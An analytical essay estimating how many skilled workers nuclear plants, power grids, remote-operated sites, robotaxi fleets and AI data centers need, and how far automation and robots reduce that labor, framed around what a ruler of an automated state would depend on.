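Most of the other workers maintain or guard the equipment. Mechanics and electricians replace worn parts, and technicians recalibrate instruments. Much of the daily work is on backup pumps and diesel generators. The plant may never need them, but workers have to start them to confirm that they work.

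A nuclear plant shuts down to refuel every 18 to 24 months, usually for about a month, and often brings in around 1,000 temporary workers. They open the reactor, replace about a third of its fuel underwater, and do jobs that can't be done while the plant is running, such as inspecting the steam generator tubes and taking the turbine apart.

Many of these workers travel from plant to plant. If each reactor shuts down for one month in 18, a country needs 18 reactors to keep one crew busy all the time. A ruler with only one or two reactors would have to pay the crew to wait or hire it from abroad.

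Larger plants use their staff more efficiently. EPA (2023), the US Environmental Protection Agency, fitted a formula to staffing data from American nuclear plants:

$$\text{on-site utility staff} = 328 + 0.3235 \times \text{capacity in MW}$$

This gives about 650 people for a 1,000 MW plant and 975 for one twice as large. The fixed 328 presumably covers work that depends little on the reactor's size, such as security and training. Jenson and colleagues' lower figure of 544 is consistent with these estimates because they used the average staff per megawatt of a fleet whose plants mostly exceed 1,000 MW.

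Some of this work isn't physically necessary. In *Manning Madness*, Devanney quotes figures from the consultancy Navigant showing that the median plant had 241 staff in the late 1970s and 913 in the early 1990s. He mainly blames the rules that followed Three Mile Island, though plants also got larger over that period, which explains part of the increase. A ruler who cared less about safety could probably run a reactor with far fewer people than American plants use, but with a higher risk of losing it in an accident.

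Nuclear workers also need replacing. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) cites a projection that the United States must hire and train about 4,000 people a year until 2050 just to staff its existing plants. EPA puts the nuclear generation workforce at about 65,000 in 2017, so this is roughly 6% of the workforce a year. At that rate, a state that stopped training would lose about a quarter of its nuclear workers in five years.

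### Smaller crews for small reactors

In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made it easier to run new reactors with fewer operators. Its Part 53 rules, which took effect on April 29 according to the American Nuclear Society, let a company propose its own minimum crew size and support it with an analysis of the operators' tasks.

Part 53 relaxes operator requirements most for reactors that could get through an accident without human action. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains that operators at these plants can work under a general license instead of individual ones. Somebody must still monitor the reactor continually. The rule itself, eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, also requires that these operators be able to shut the reactor down from wherever they are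 and send maintenance staff promptly. All plants under Part 53 must have an engineer available for situations that the procedures and training don't cover. The NRC has thus relaxed the rules for routine operation much more than those for handling unforeseen faults, which is the hardest work to automate.

A second set of rules, Part 57, would go further for microreactors, which produce up to about 20 MW. The NRC's proposal in the Federal Register (2026) provides for remote or autonomous operation, and the agency doesn't expect to station a full-time inspector at each reactor. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet.

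Part 57 was still a proposal in late October 2026, although the NRC had finalized a different rule that lets companies reuse test data from government reactor projects. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) describes that rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under a 2025 executive order to speed up licensing. There is also little operating experience. SEJ's *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules* noted in the spring that no commercial microreactor was running anywhere in the world.

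Microreactors would have to run without most of the fixed staff as well as the operators. About 60 of them produce as much power as one large Westinghouse reactor. If each needed just five people for security and upkeep, the fleet would need 300, plus the factory workers who refuel and refurbish the reactors. That could still be an improvement for a ruler, because a broken microreactor would cut the supply by less than 2% and a truck might be able to bring a replacement.

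### Running and repairing the grid

A short circuit can destroy equipment within seconds, so the grid's protection has to be automatic. When a branch touches a power line, a relay detects the surge of current and opens a circuit breaker, usually within about a tenth of a second. The breaker often closes again by itself a moment later, which restores power if the branch has fallen clear.

Generation must also match demand from moment to moment. If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down, and the grid's frequency drops at an initial rate of

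$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,p}{2H}$$

Here $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $p$ is the lost power as a share of the generators' total capacity, and $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply full power. On a 60-hertz grid with $H = 4$, losing 5% of capacity makes the frequency fall by about 0.4 hertz per second. Without a response, it would fall in under two seconds to 59.3 hertz, which is low enough to trigger emergency cutoffs on some grids. Automatic controls on other generators respond first. Over the following minutes, dispatch software calculates which stations should produce more.

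People supervise all this and make the decisions in an emergency. In February 2021, cold weather in Texas disabled power plants and their supporting equipment just as demand for heating soared. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) recounts that the grid could not meet demand and operators had to disconnect customers. The whole system came within about five minutes of collapse. But operators do this work with data and switches, so AI could plausibly take it over much sooner than it could repair a line.

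Line repair takes far more people. Hurricane Beryl struck Houston on July 8, 2024, and about 2.2 million customers of the utility CenterPoint lost power. Well over 10,000 workers, most of them from other utilities and contractors, cleared trees, set new poles, strung wire and replaced small transformers. They took about eleven days to reconnect nearly everyone, which adds up to at least 110,000 days of work, or about one for every 20 customers who lost power. With a tenth as many workers, the same repairs would have taken almost four months.

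Not all of those workers were highly skilled. A line worker typically trains for three or four years, but newcomers need much less time to learn to clear branches or drive trucks. Robots have begun to do some line work. China's State Grid uses them to connect live wires, although a crew still has to take each robot to the pole and supervise it.

A large substation transformer can weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers build it to order, often with a wait of two years or more. If one fails, a ruler without a spare depends on a factory that is probably in another country. Even with a spare, a specialized crew needs some weeks to move it, fill it with oil and test it.

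Restarting a grid after a total blackout takes fewer workers but more judgment. Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and controls before they can produce any, so operators begin with stations that can start without outside power, often hydroelectric ones, or with power from a neighboring country. They use these to start other stations and reconnect customers in small blocks, because too large a block would overload the generators and shut them down again.

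Spain and Portugal lost power on April 28, 2025. Spain had restored almost all of its supply by the next morning, some 16 hours later, with help from power lines from France and Morocco. The restart took hours, while Houston's repairs took days, because the equipment was largely undamaged. But national blackouts are so rare that few operators have ever restarted a grid outside a simulator, so Bainbridge's worry about unpracticed skills applies to them.

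### How long a grid would run if nobody came to work

No country has tried to run its grid without skilled workers, so how long one would last has to be estimated from its parts. The Straight Dope's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* breaks the problem into how long each power plant can run unattended and how many can fail before the whole grid goes down.

Coal plants would run out of fuel first. The coal plant in Jenson and colleagues' table burns an average of about 6,600 short tons a day. It may have weeks of coal piled outside, but the bunkers that feed the boiler usually hold a day's supply or less, and people driving bulldozers keep them full. Gas plants would run until the pipelines lost pressure, perhaps for some days. Reactors have fuel for months, and hydroelectric, wind and solar plants need no fuel deliveries.

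Today's grids also need people to decide which plants to start for the next day's demand and to restart plants that have shut themselves down. Without them, the first large mismatch between supply and demand could black out a region, and nobody would be there to restore power. Most of a present-day grid would probably be dark within a few days, and possibly within hours.

An automated state would have software to make these decisions, and perhaps machines to deliver the fuel. Physical faults would then limit how long the grid could run without skilled workers. Suppose each power plant has a fault that someone must repair on site once every 300 days on average, and the country has 25% more capacity than it needs. With no repairs, the share of plants still working after $t$ days is $e^{-t/300}$. Supply falls short when this share drops below 80%, after about 67 days. With 50% spare capacity,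 supply falls short after about 122 days.

Without repair crews, local power lines would fail gradually. The average American customer has about one lasting power cut a year, not counting the worst storms. If every cut needed a crew to repair it, about 78% of customers would still have power after three months and 37% after a year. More would keep power where operators can reroute it around a fault, and far fewer would if a hurricane hit.

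An automated grid might therefore work tolerably for two to four months without repairs, and some places would keep power longer. National Geographic points out that a microgrid, a small local network with its own solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, needs little human control. A ruler could use microgrids to keep barracks and data centers running long after households had lost power.

Nuclear plants are the exception, because nobody can safely abandon them. Their fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, and at most existing plants pumps must keep cooling it. If the grid fails, the pumps depend on diesel generators, which typically have fuel for about a week. A ruler with such reactors therefore needs at least some of their staff even when the reactors are producing no electricity.

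### Finding faults before they cause failures

Predictive maintenance software monitors equipment for early signs of trouble, such as a change in a turbine's vibration or gases dissolved in a transformer's oil. Somebody still has to make the repair, but it is often smaller. Suppose a utility has 100 faults a year, each of which takes 100 hours of work to repair after a breakdown. If sensors detect 60 of them early enough to fix in 20 hours each, the total falls from 10,000 hours to 5,200. False alarms reduce the benefit, since 50 needless inspections of 10 hours each would add 500 hours.

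Monitoring can also reduce the number of repairs. If it detects a worn bearing early, mechanics can replace the bearing before it damages the shaft. Companies can also overhaul only the machines that show signs of wear, instead of overhauling all of them on a fixed schedule, which avoids mistakes in reassembling healthy machines.

Robots reduce the work of inspecting equipment. Some are thin enough to crawl through the gap between a generator's rotor and its casing, so a crew no longer has to pull out a rotor weighing many tons just to look for damage. Drones can photograph power lines much faster than people on foot, though a crew must still climb up or bring a bucket truck to replace a cracked insulator.

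Advance warning of faults may be worth more to a ruler than the hours saved. A plant that must fix breakdowns immediately always needs mechanics nearby. If most faults give several weeks' notice, one trusted crew can travel around the country fixing them in turn. But this doesn't work for storms, which can break thousands of sound poles and wires in one night and require the largest crews.

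## Remote operation centers and sites without staff

Somebody has to know where to send a traveling crew. Many companies give that job to a remote operation center, a control room that runs distant sites that have few or no staff. Hydroelectric companies began doing this decades ago, and mines, oil platforms, airports and taxi fleets have followed.

### What moves and what stays

A hydroelectric station may have an operator on every shift who reads the gauges, listens to the turbines, opens the gates when a dispatcher phones, and resets equipment after minor faults. To run the station remotely, its owner needs another way to do each of these tasks.

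Sensors and cameras replace the operator's rounds. They measure what an engineer expected to matter, such as the temperature of a bearing, but can miss things a person would notice, like the smell of hot insulation. Communication links carry readings to the operation center and commands back, usually by two separate routes in case one fails. Automatic controls at the station handle anything that must happen within a fraction of a second, such as stopping a turbine that spins too fast.

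The owner also has to decide who controls the machines. Industrial equipment often has a switch marked "local" and "remote." A mechanic turns it to local before starting work, so that nobody hundreds of kilometers away can start the machine. A hostile mechanic could use the same switch to lock out the center. A ruler could have the switches removed, but mechanics would then be in more danger and might refuse to work.

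Operators at the center monitor alarms from many sites. They clear some faults by resetting equipment remotely and send a crew to fix the rest. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five employees, so 20 stations with an operator on every shift need about 100 operators, while a center with two posts needs about ten. Mechanics' work doesn't shrink in the same way, because changing a bearing takes as many hours as before, plus the drive to the site.

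Faults that need a visit also last longer. Suppose a station has 20 faults a year and a resident operator fixes each in an hour. If a remote center clears 17 of them in ten minutes each, but the other three wait 24 hours for a crew, the station is down for about 75 hours a year instead of 20. Its availability falls from 99.8% to 99.1%, which most owners would accept in order to employ 90% fewer operators.

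### How long sites go between visits

The time between visits varies enormously, even among sites that people describe as unstaffed:

| Site | Typical time between visits |
|---|---|
| Unattended hydroelectric station | Days to weeks |
| Onshore wind turbine | Six months to a year for planned service, plus extra visits for faults |
| Older unattended gas platform | A few weeks |
| Oseberg H oil platform, Norway | Six months to a year, by design |
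| Rio Tinto's iron ore mines, Australia | None, because crews are there every day |
| Airport with a remote control tower | None, because other staff are there every day |

Snowy Hydro runs the power stations of Australia's Snowy Mountains from one control room in Cooma. But somebody still has to walk along a large dam regularly to look for seepage, even if its turbines run well by themselves.

The best-known remote operations center in mining is Rio Tinto's in Perth. About 400 people there schedule and supervise mines, railways and ports roughly 1,500 kilometers to the north, where driverless trucks and trains carry much of the ore. The driverless trains don't have to stop to change drivers, as trains there used to. Yet the company's iron ore business still employs well over 10,000 people, including the mechanics and electricians who maintain the trucks and trains.

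Oseberg H, which began production in 2018, comes much closer to running without people. It has no living quarters, helicopter deck or toilet. Operators at another platform control it, and maintenance crews cross to it from a ship. It can go a long time between visits partly because its oil and gas flow through a pipeline to the other platform, where a resident crew runs the complicated equipment that separates them.

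Since 2021, controllers have directed aircraft at London City Airport from screens more than 100 kilometers away. Firefighters and runway inspectors still work at the airport. Moving one tower's work to a remote center doesn't by itself reduce the number of controllers, since each still handles one airport. The larger saving comes when one controller can cover several quiet airports, as Norway's center in Bodø is designed to allow.

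### Driverless taxis

The figures for driverless taxis are better than for any of these, because regulators and politicians have demanded them. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs the largest American fleet. When one of its cars meets something ambiguous, such as an oddly parked truck, the software sends a question to a remote assistant. The assistant might suggest a path around the truck, which the software can accept or reject. The car keeps driving itself while it waits, and the software often works out what to do before anyone answers.

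Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, also uses remote assistants. It told US Senator Edward Markey that they can only advise, and that a truck that gets no answer will pull off the road. Tesla lets its assistants drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often their assistants help.

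Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars as of February 17, 2026, or one for every 43 cars, though not all the cars are on the road at once. Covering 70 posts around the clock would take about 350 employees. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week at the time. If a human driver completes two rides an hour and works 40 hours a week, the same service would need about 5,000 drivers.

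The ratio has probably changed since then. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports a fleet of 4,488 cars in November 2026, and Waymo says its cars have been sending fewer requests for help per mile.

Waymo's reply to Markey describes the assistants as a relatively small portion of the support staff. The others, who work elsewhere, include mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, security guards, and workers who get the cars ready for passengers. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a contractor from Waymo's San Francisco depots, and King (2026), in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, likewise describes people cleaning up what passengers leave behind. A ruler could replace a cleaner within days, but not a mechanic who knows the cars' sensors. The taxi driver's job has disappeared, but people still have to look after the car, and they now do so at the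 depot.

### When hundreds of cars need help at once

A power failure on December 20, 2025 affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to a regulatory filing by Waymo (2026), this caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the requests began to far exceed their usual number, and cars waited at intersections for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

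Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself in more than 96% of these stops, and somebody had to go and move it in the other cases, of which there were at most 64. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

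A little arithmetic shows how a center that copes easily on a normal day can be overwhelmed. Suppose $N$ cars share $c$ assistants, each request takes an assistant $s$ minutes, and each car drives for $d$ minutes between requests. Once every assistant is busy, the average time a car spends stopped per request is

$$w = \frac{Ns}{c} - d$$

With 800 cars, 50 assistants and half a minute per request, $Ns/c$ is 8 minutes. If each car asks for help once an hour, the assistants have time to spare. But if each car meets a dark traffic light every two minutes of driving and asks about each one, it drives for two minutes and then waits for six. These numbers are invented because Waymo doesn't publish the real ones, but they show that cars in working order can still stand idle three quarters of the time.

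Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure." The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports, which could have made it harder for cars to reach an assistant. Waymo says it can now mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer questions to assistants. The fix is easy, but it addresses only a problem that has already happened.

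The city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came in between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

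Firefighters and other emergency workers moved some of the cars. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, officials and Waymo later agreed that the company had relied too much on such help. A count of Waymo's own staff would therefore leave out some of the people it needed that night. In an automated state, people who disliked the ruler might leave the cars where they were.

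Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show on July 4, 2026. Remote assistants cannot recharge a car, and ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed towing.

### One flaw in every car

Sometimes the remote center has no chance to help. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city but continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets. Waymo says the incidents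 caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo had already tried to solve this problem. Similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and changes, and the company had begun to bring back freeway rides in late July. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) quotes the department blaming "recurring incursions" into construction zones.

A remote assistant who waits for requests can't prevent an error that the software doesn't flag. A human driver who ignored the barriers would have lost one license, but because all the cars run much the same software, three cars that ignored them on one road gave regulators a reason to take the whole fleet off California's freeways.

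### Fewer people in fewer rooms

Remote operation appeals to rulers. If a few hundred people can supervise what used to take thousands, the ruler has fewer people to win over or watch, and they don't need to live near the sites. About half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines. Messages between them and the cars take a median of 250 milliseconds one way, compared with 150 from centers in the United States, but the extra tenth of a second hardly matters because the assistants are giving advice. If everyone in San Francisco went on strike, the depots would close, but the assistants would be unaffected.

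So far, Waymo has sent only the simpler part of this work abroad. Its most experienced assistants, who deal with collisions, the police and towing, are all in the United States. Markey's office argues that using any foreign assistants is a security risk, and that they may not know American traffic rules. It also cites a case in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information. A ruler who sent the same work abroad would still need experienced people at home for emergencies.

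Concentration also gives the remaining staff more power. If 100 operators are spread over 20 dams, a walkout at one dam stops only that dam, but if ten operators run all 20 from one room, a walkout there could stop every dam that can't run by itself. The ruler's enemies also need to hit fewer targets. Waymo spreads its assistants over four sites so that others can take over if one fails, but this requires spare capacity. If four equal centers are running at full capacity and one fails, each of the other three needs a third more capacity to cover the lost work.

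Designers must also decide what a machine should do when it loses contact, and the choice is especially hard for armed drones. Waymo's cars look for a safe place to stop. This is sensible for a taxi, but it lets anyone who can cut the links stop the fleet. A machine that carries on by itself is harder to sabotage, but nobody can correct it if it goes wrong.

A traveling crew can also be overwhelmed when many sites fail at once. Suppose one crew looks after 40 sites, each site needs a repair every 80 days on average, and each repair takes a day. The crew is normally busy only half the time, but if a storm or a bad software update disables all 40 sites on the same day, the last one waits 40 days. The ruler is also most likely to be in political trouble on a day like that.

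### The easiest sites went first

Companies removed staff where the equipment was simple, faults were few and a stoppage did little harm. A platform with a crew does the difficult work for Oseberg H, and a wind farm with one broken turbine still produces nearly all its power. Yearly visits to such sites are therefore a poor guide to how often a refinery or a chip factory would need them.

Taxis are harder to automate than turbines, but their owner can take them off the road, whereas most infrastructure, such as a city's water supply, can't be paused. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its entire San Francisco service on November 23, 2026, with storms on the way.

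## Data centers

Much of an automated state's software would run in data centers, buildings full of computers that must stay on even when a storm is coming. The largest AI data centers hold more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing, often with eight in each server.

### Who works there and what breaks

Hardware technicians replace failed server and network parts. Electricians maintain the transformers, switchgear, batteries and backup generators, while mechanics maintain the pumps, chillers and fans that carry heat away. Guards control the doors. Software and network engineers can mostly work elsewhere. Manufacturers send their own specialists for difficult repairs.

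A data center has so many parts that something is nearly always broken. *MCCL* (2026) repeats an estimate that if each link between a server and its network switch lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour. (Five years is about 43,800 hours, and dividing by 100,000 gives 26 minutes.) Real links may last far longer. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites an Alibaba figure that 0.057% of these links fail each month. At that rate, 100,000 links would have one failure about every 13 hours, though the figure may leave out links that fail only briefly.

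The best recent breakdown of what interrupts training comes from Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which lists 678 interruptions on about 32,000 GPUs. The GPUs' memory caused 23% of them, devices on the connections inside the server 18%, faulty GPU computation 7%, and network switches and cables 5%. Cooling caused only two interruptions, but pumps and fans may fail more often than that, because a backup usually takes over before the failure affects the servers. A mechanic still has to fix the broken one.

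Other operators report a different mix of faults. At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) found that 46% of fault tickets concerned software, 41% hardware, and 13% the building or its environment. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of its server failures to power faults, which the company supplying the computers promptly fixed. In one part of that project, automation recovered from 89 of 99 recorded failures by restarting the work, which doesn't repair broken hardware.

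### Repairing one network link

Long network links use optical fiber. A transceiver at each end, about the size of a finger, plugs into a socket and converts electrical signals to light and back. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes how technicians at Microsoft repair a link that has failed or is "flapping" (repeatedly dropping out and coming back).

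When a network link fails, a technician first reseats the transceiver by pulling it out, waiting a few seconds and pushing it back in. This restarts the device and may improve a corroded electrical contact. If the same link fails again soon, a technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the cable, then inspects both. A fast link may have eight fibers in one cable, and each must be inspected separately. A speck of dirt may disrupt the link only at certain temperatures or humidity levels, so the fault can come and go. If cleaning doesn't work, technicians replace the transceivers and eventually the cable, which usually means laying new fiber beside and above the racks. As a last resort, they replace the server's network card, the switch or one of the switch's circuit boards.

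This procedure hardly requires a diagnosis. Technicians try the easiest fix first and move on if it fails, so the early stages are well suited to AI-directed labor. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) supports this with results from Meta's ordinary servers, comparing a network card that Meta designed with one from an outside vendor. Automated diagnosis identified the right cause in only 49% of cases for Meta's card and 31% for the vendor's, yet reseating solved the problem 63% and 39% of the time.

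The hard part is to avoid disturbing anything else. Cables hang in dense bunches in front of the sockets, so a technician has to push some aside to reach the right socket. The movement can make a neighboring link lose data or drop out, which Hong and colleagues call a cascading failure. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in networks run by OpenAI and Microsoft.

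A clumsy workforce could therefore create much of its own work. If each repair causes $a$ further repairs on average, one original fault leads to

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-a}$$

repairs in total. With $a = 0.1$, the extra work is 11%. With $a = 0.5$, the workload doubles, and if $a$ reaches 1, the crew never catches up. Nobody seems to have published this number for experienced technicians, let alone for novices.

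### How many technicians 100,000 GPUs need

The table uses published failure rates as a starting point and assumes eight GPUs per server where the source doesn't give the number. The first two rows come from Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). The second row is based on a cluster of 504 GPUs that had 17 failures in 55 days.

| Training cluster | Failures or interruptions per 1,000 servers per day |
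|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs, published 2024 | 3.8 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs, 2025 | 4.9 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs, published 2026 | 2.3 |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs, published 2026 | 6.4 |

The last two rows don't fit together well. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 29 a day, but Salpekar and colleagues say that a cluster of that size has a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. They don't explain the difference, but newer equipment or the additional network layers may be less reliable. It is worth doing the calculation with both figures.

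Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions on 32,000 GPUs. Suppose the same share applies at 100,000 and every hardware failure needs one physical repair. That gives 22 to 62 repairs a day. Suppose also that a repair takes four hours of a technician's time, including fetching the part and testing the server, and that a technician spends six hours of each eight-hour shift on repairs. With $R$ repairs a day, $h$ hours per repair, three shifts and $w$ working hours per shift,

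$$\text{technicians per shift} = \frac{R\,h}{3w}$$

The data center would need 5 technicians per shift at the lower failure rate and 14 at the higher one. If it takes five employees to fill each post around the clock, the data center would employ 25 to 70 hardware technicians.

The four hours are a guess, and the result changes in proportion to it. The calculation overstates the work by including some hardware failures that need only a reset or new firmware (the software built into a device), and understates it by leaving out parts, such as fans and spare power supplies, that may need replacing without interrupting training. An independent figure suggests the lower estimate is reasonable. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month. If that means 2% to 5% of servers, 12,500 servers would have 8 to 21 failures a day and need two to five technicians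 per shift.

The building also needs electricians, mechanics and guards. If they fill another 15 posts around the clock, that adds 75 employees, for a total of 100 to 145. A data center this size might use 150 to 200 megawatts. Producing that much power takes roughly 90 to 120 people on site at the staffing levels of a typical American nuclear plant, so the power supply could need about as many workers as the data center itself.

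These are small numbers for a state, but hiring can still be difficult. In Uptime Institute's 2022 survey, 53% of data center operators had trouble finding qualified candidates, up from 38% in 2018, and companies have built many data centers since. tbreak, a technology site, reports that some locations are short of technicians. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) reports that Meta has started programs meant to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year. Those trades take years to learn, while a newcomer can probably learn to reseat transceivers in weeks. A ruler would therefore find it easier to replace the people who work on the servers than the people who keep the building powered and cooled.

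### Why repairs can wait

Meta took an average of 126 hours to repair network cards of its own design and 198 hours to repair the vendor's. Reseating a card takes minutes, so very little of that time can have been hands-on work. Most of it must have been waiting, diagnosis and repeated attempts.

Such delays have little effect on a data center because it has thousands of nearly identical servers and can move work from one to another. At 1.8 hardware failures per 1,000 servers per day, the lower rate above, repairs lasting five to eight days would keep only 0.9% to 1.5% of the servers out of use. If every repair took 52 days, the share would be about 9%.

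Training a large model is an exception, because thousands of GPUs have to work in sync and one failure can stop them all. Software is reducing this problem. With Meta's older method, every failure stopped the whole job for up to ten minutes, and with a failure every 18 minutes, only 44% of the time went to useful training. Meta's newer method splits the GPUs into groups that each train on different data, and restarts only the group with the failure while the others continue. That raised the useful share to 80%. The broken server still needs repair, but not urgently. Repairs are even less urgent for a ruler who only wants to run existing models.

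### Faults that no technician can fix

Meta's slowest repairs were caused by a software mistake rather than worn parts. About 3% of its new network cards began to prevent servers from starting, and staff opened hundreds of repair tickets. The faulty software, which was used only during startup, couldn't handle unusually large messages. Finding the mistake took three weeks, partly because engineers had no way to record the messages a server received while it was starting. They also couldn't install the correction in the usual way, which required the server to start. Recovery took six weeks in total.

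Technicians could not have solved the problem by reseating those cards. Engineers had to read and change the card's software, and Meta had such engineers because it had designed the card itself. *From ASIC to Fleet* puts the time to fix comparable startup bugs in vendors' cards at 10 to 20 weeks, and one vendor took 52 weeks to fix a serious bug of another kind. A state that buys its equipment abroad may depend on the vendor's engineers for such fixes.

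AI could probably shorten such searches a lot, since today's models already do long and difficult software work. It is also getting better at diagnosing hardware. *First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that monitor millions of optical links at the Chinese company Baidu. The agents learned from seven months of records, including tickets that described what technicians did and what caused each fault. Over ten weeks, the agents reduced link failures by more than 60%. People still reviewed critical operations, and the gains didn't extend to failed fans and power supplies.

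Some faults are hard for software to detect. For example, a GPU can produce wrong numbers without reporting an error. Meta traced 37 interruptions of this general kind to just seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. Lablup found that 3 of its 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. A ruler short of experts could discard the few worst servers without learning what was wrong with them.

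### Robots in the aisles

Hong and colleagues adapted the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars to describe how far robots have taken over repairs:

| Level | Who does the repair |
|---|---|
| 0 | Skilled technicians, by hand |
| 1 | Technicians, with automated devices that they operate |
| 2 | Machines, for specialized tasks, under supervision or by teleoperation |
| 3 | Machines, for whole tasks from start to finish, with limited supervision |
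| 4 | Machines, for every repair, without supervision |

In 2024, Microsoft had prototypes between levels 2 and 3. One had a narrow gripper that slid between cables, eased them apart and pulled out a transceiver. Another separated the transceiver from its cable, then cleaned and inspected both. It could inspect eight fibers in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and requested help if it couldn't clean a part. Neither could lay a new cable. One of the team's biggest difficulties was that dozens of transceiver designs were in use, with different shapes and release tabs.

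Hong and colleagues avoided humanoid robots. Racks can be taller than a person, and human fingers are too big for the gaps between cables, so technicians sometimes pull on the cable itself. Many small machines built for particular tasks would also be easier to repair than one complicated robot. The team worried that complicated robots might turn data center technicians into robot technicians.

Microsoft's *CRAFT*, a page about the team's later work, describes a robot that removed and replaced every connector on a switch from one of Nvidia's GB200 systems. It gives the success rate only as "high," though in a crowded rack the exact rate matters less than how often the robot disturbs another cable. The team has also used two robot arms together, one to part the cables with a tool inspired by chopsticks and the other to insert the transceiver. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) describes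 switches whose cables are less than a millimeter apart, and reports that people still do much of the installing, routing and replacing.

Meta has tried robots in working data centers. WIRED first reported the trials, based on interviews with current and former employees, and TechRepublic summarizes its findings. Since June 2025, two two-armed robots from Watney Robotics have practiced cabling at Meta's site in Altoona, Iowa. Meta has also tested an arm from Kinova that switches servers off and on, and machines from ABB that reseat components at a site in New Albany, Ohio.

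The Watney robots were slower than technicians and worked under supervision. Across Meta's robots, people had to open doors, guide machines between buildings and wait for batteries to recharge. An inventory robot had a black-and-white camera, so it couldn't tell a green warning light from a red one, though that should be cheap to fix. Robots also can't yet do the intensive cabling that Nvidia's newer GB300 systems require, a more serious limit that Meta has acknowledged internally. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

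One Meta worker guessed that a successful cable-swapping robot could remove up to 80% of the work in some jobs. If robots did 80% of *all* hardware repairs, the shift of 14 technicians in the calculation above would shrink to three. Those three would do the repairs the robots had failed at and also repair the robots. Guards may be easier to replace, since data centers are already buying robot dogs to patrol their grounds. Fortune (2026) quotes the maker of these robots, Boston Dynamics, as saying that interest has surged.

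### Designing repair out

Owners can also build data centers that need fewer repairs. Araujo and colleagues describe networks that split each server's network connections into four or eight parallel ones, which run through separate sets of switches. When a link between switches fails, the network cards stop using it within a fraction of a second. Technicians still repair these links eventually, but the operators give the work low priority, and very small teams run networks with thousands of switches. One weak point is the transceiver in the server. In OpenAI's design, all of a card's connections pass through it, so the training job stops if it fails.

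Some designs leave technicians fewer parts to handle. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that the trays holding the processors in its Vera Rubin racks would have no internal cables, and said this would make assembly and servicing up to 18 times as fast. Engineers are also moving the optical parts of a link inside the package that holds the chip, where nobody can replace them. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) calculates how built-in spare lasers would reduce the failure rate. If the spares run out, the owner has to replace a much larger and more expensive unit, which has to be made in a chip factory.

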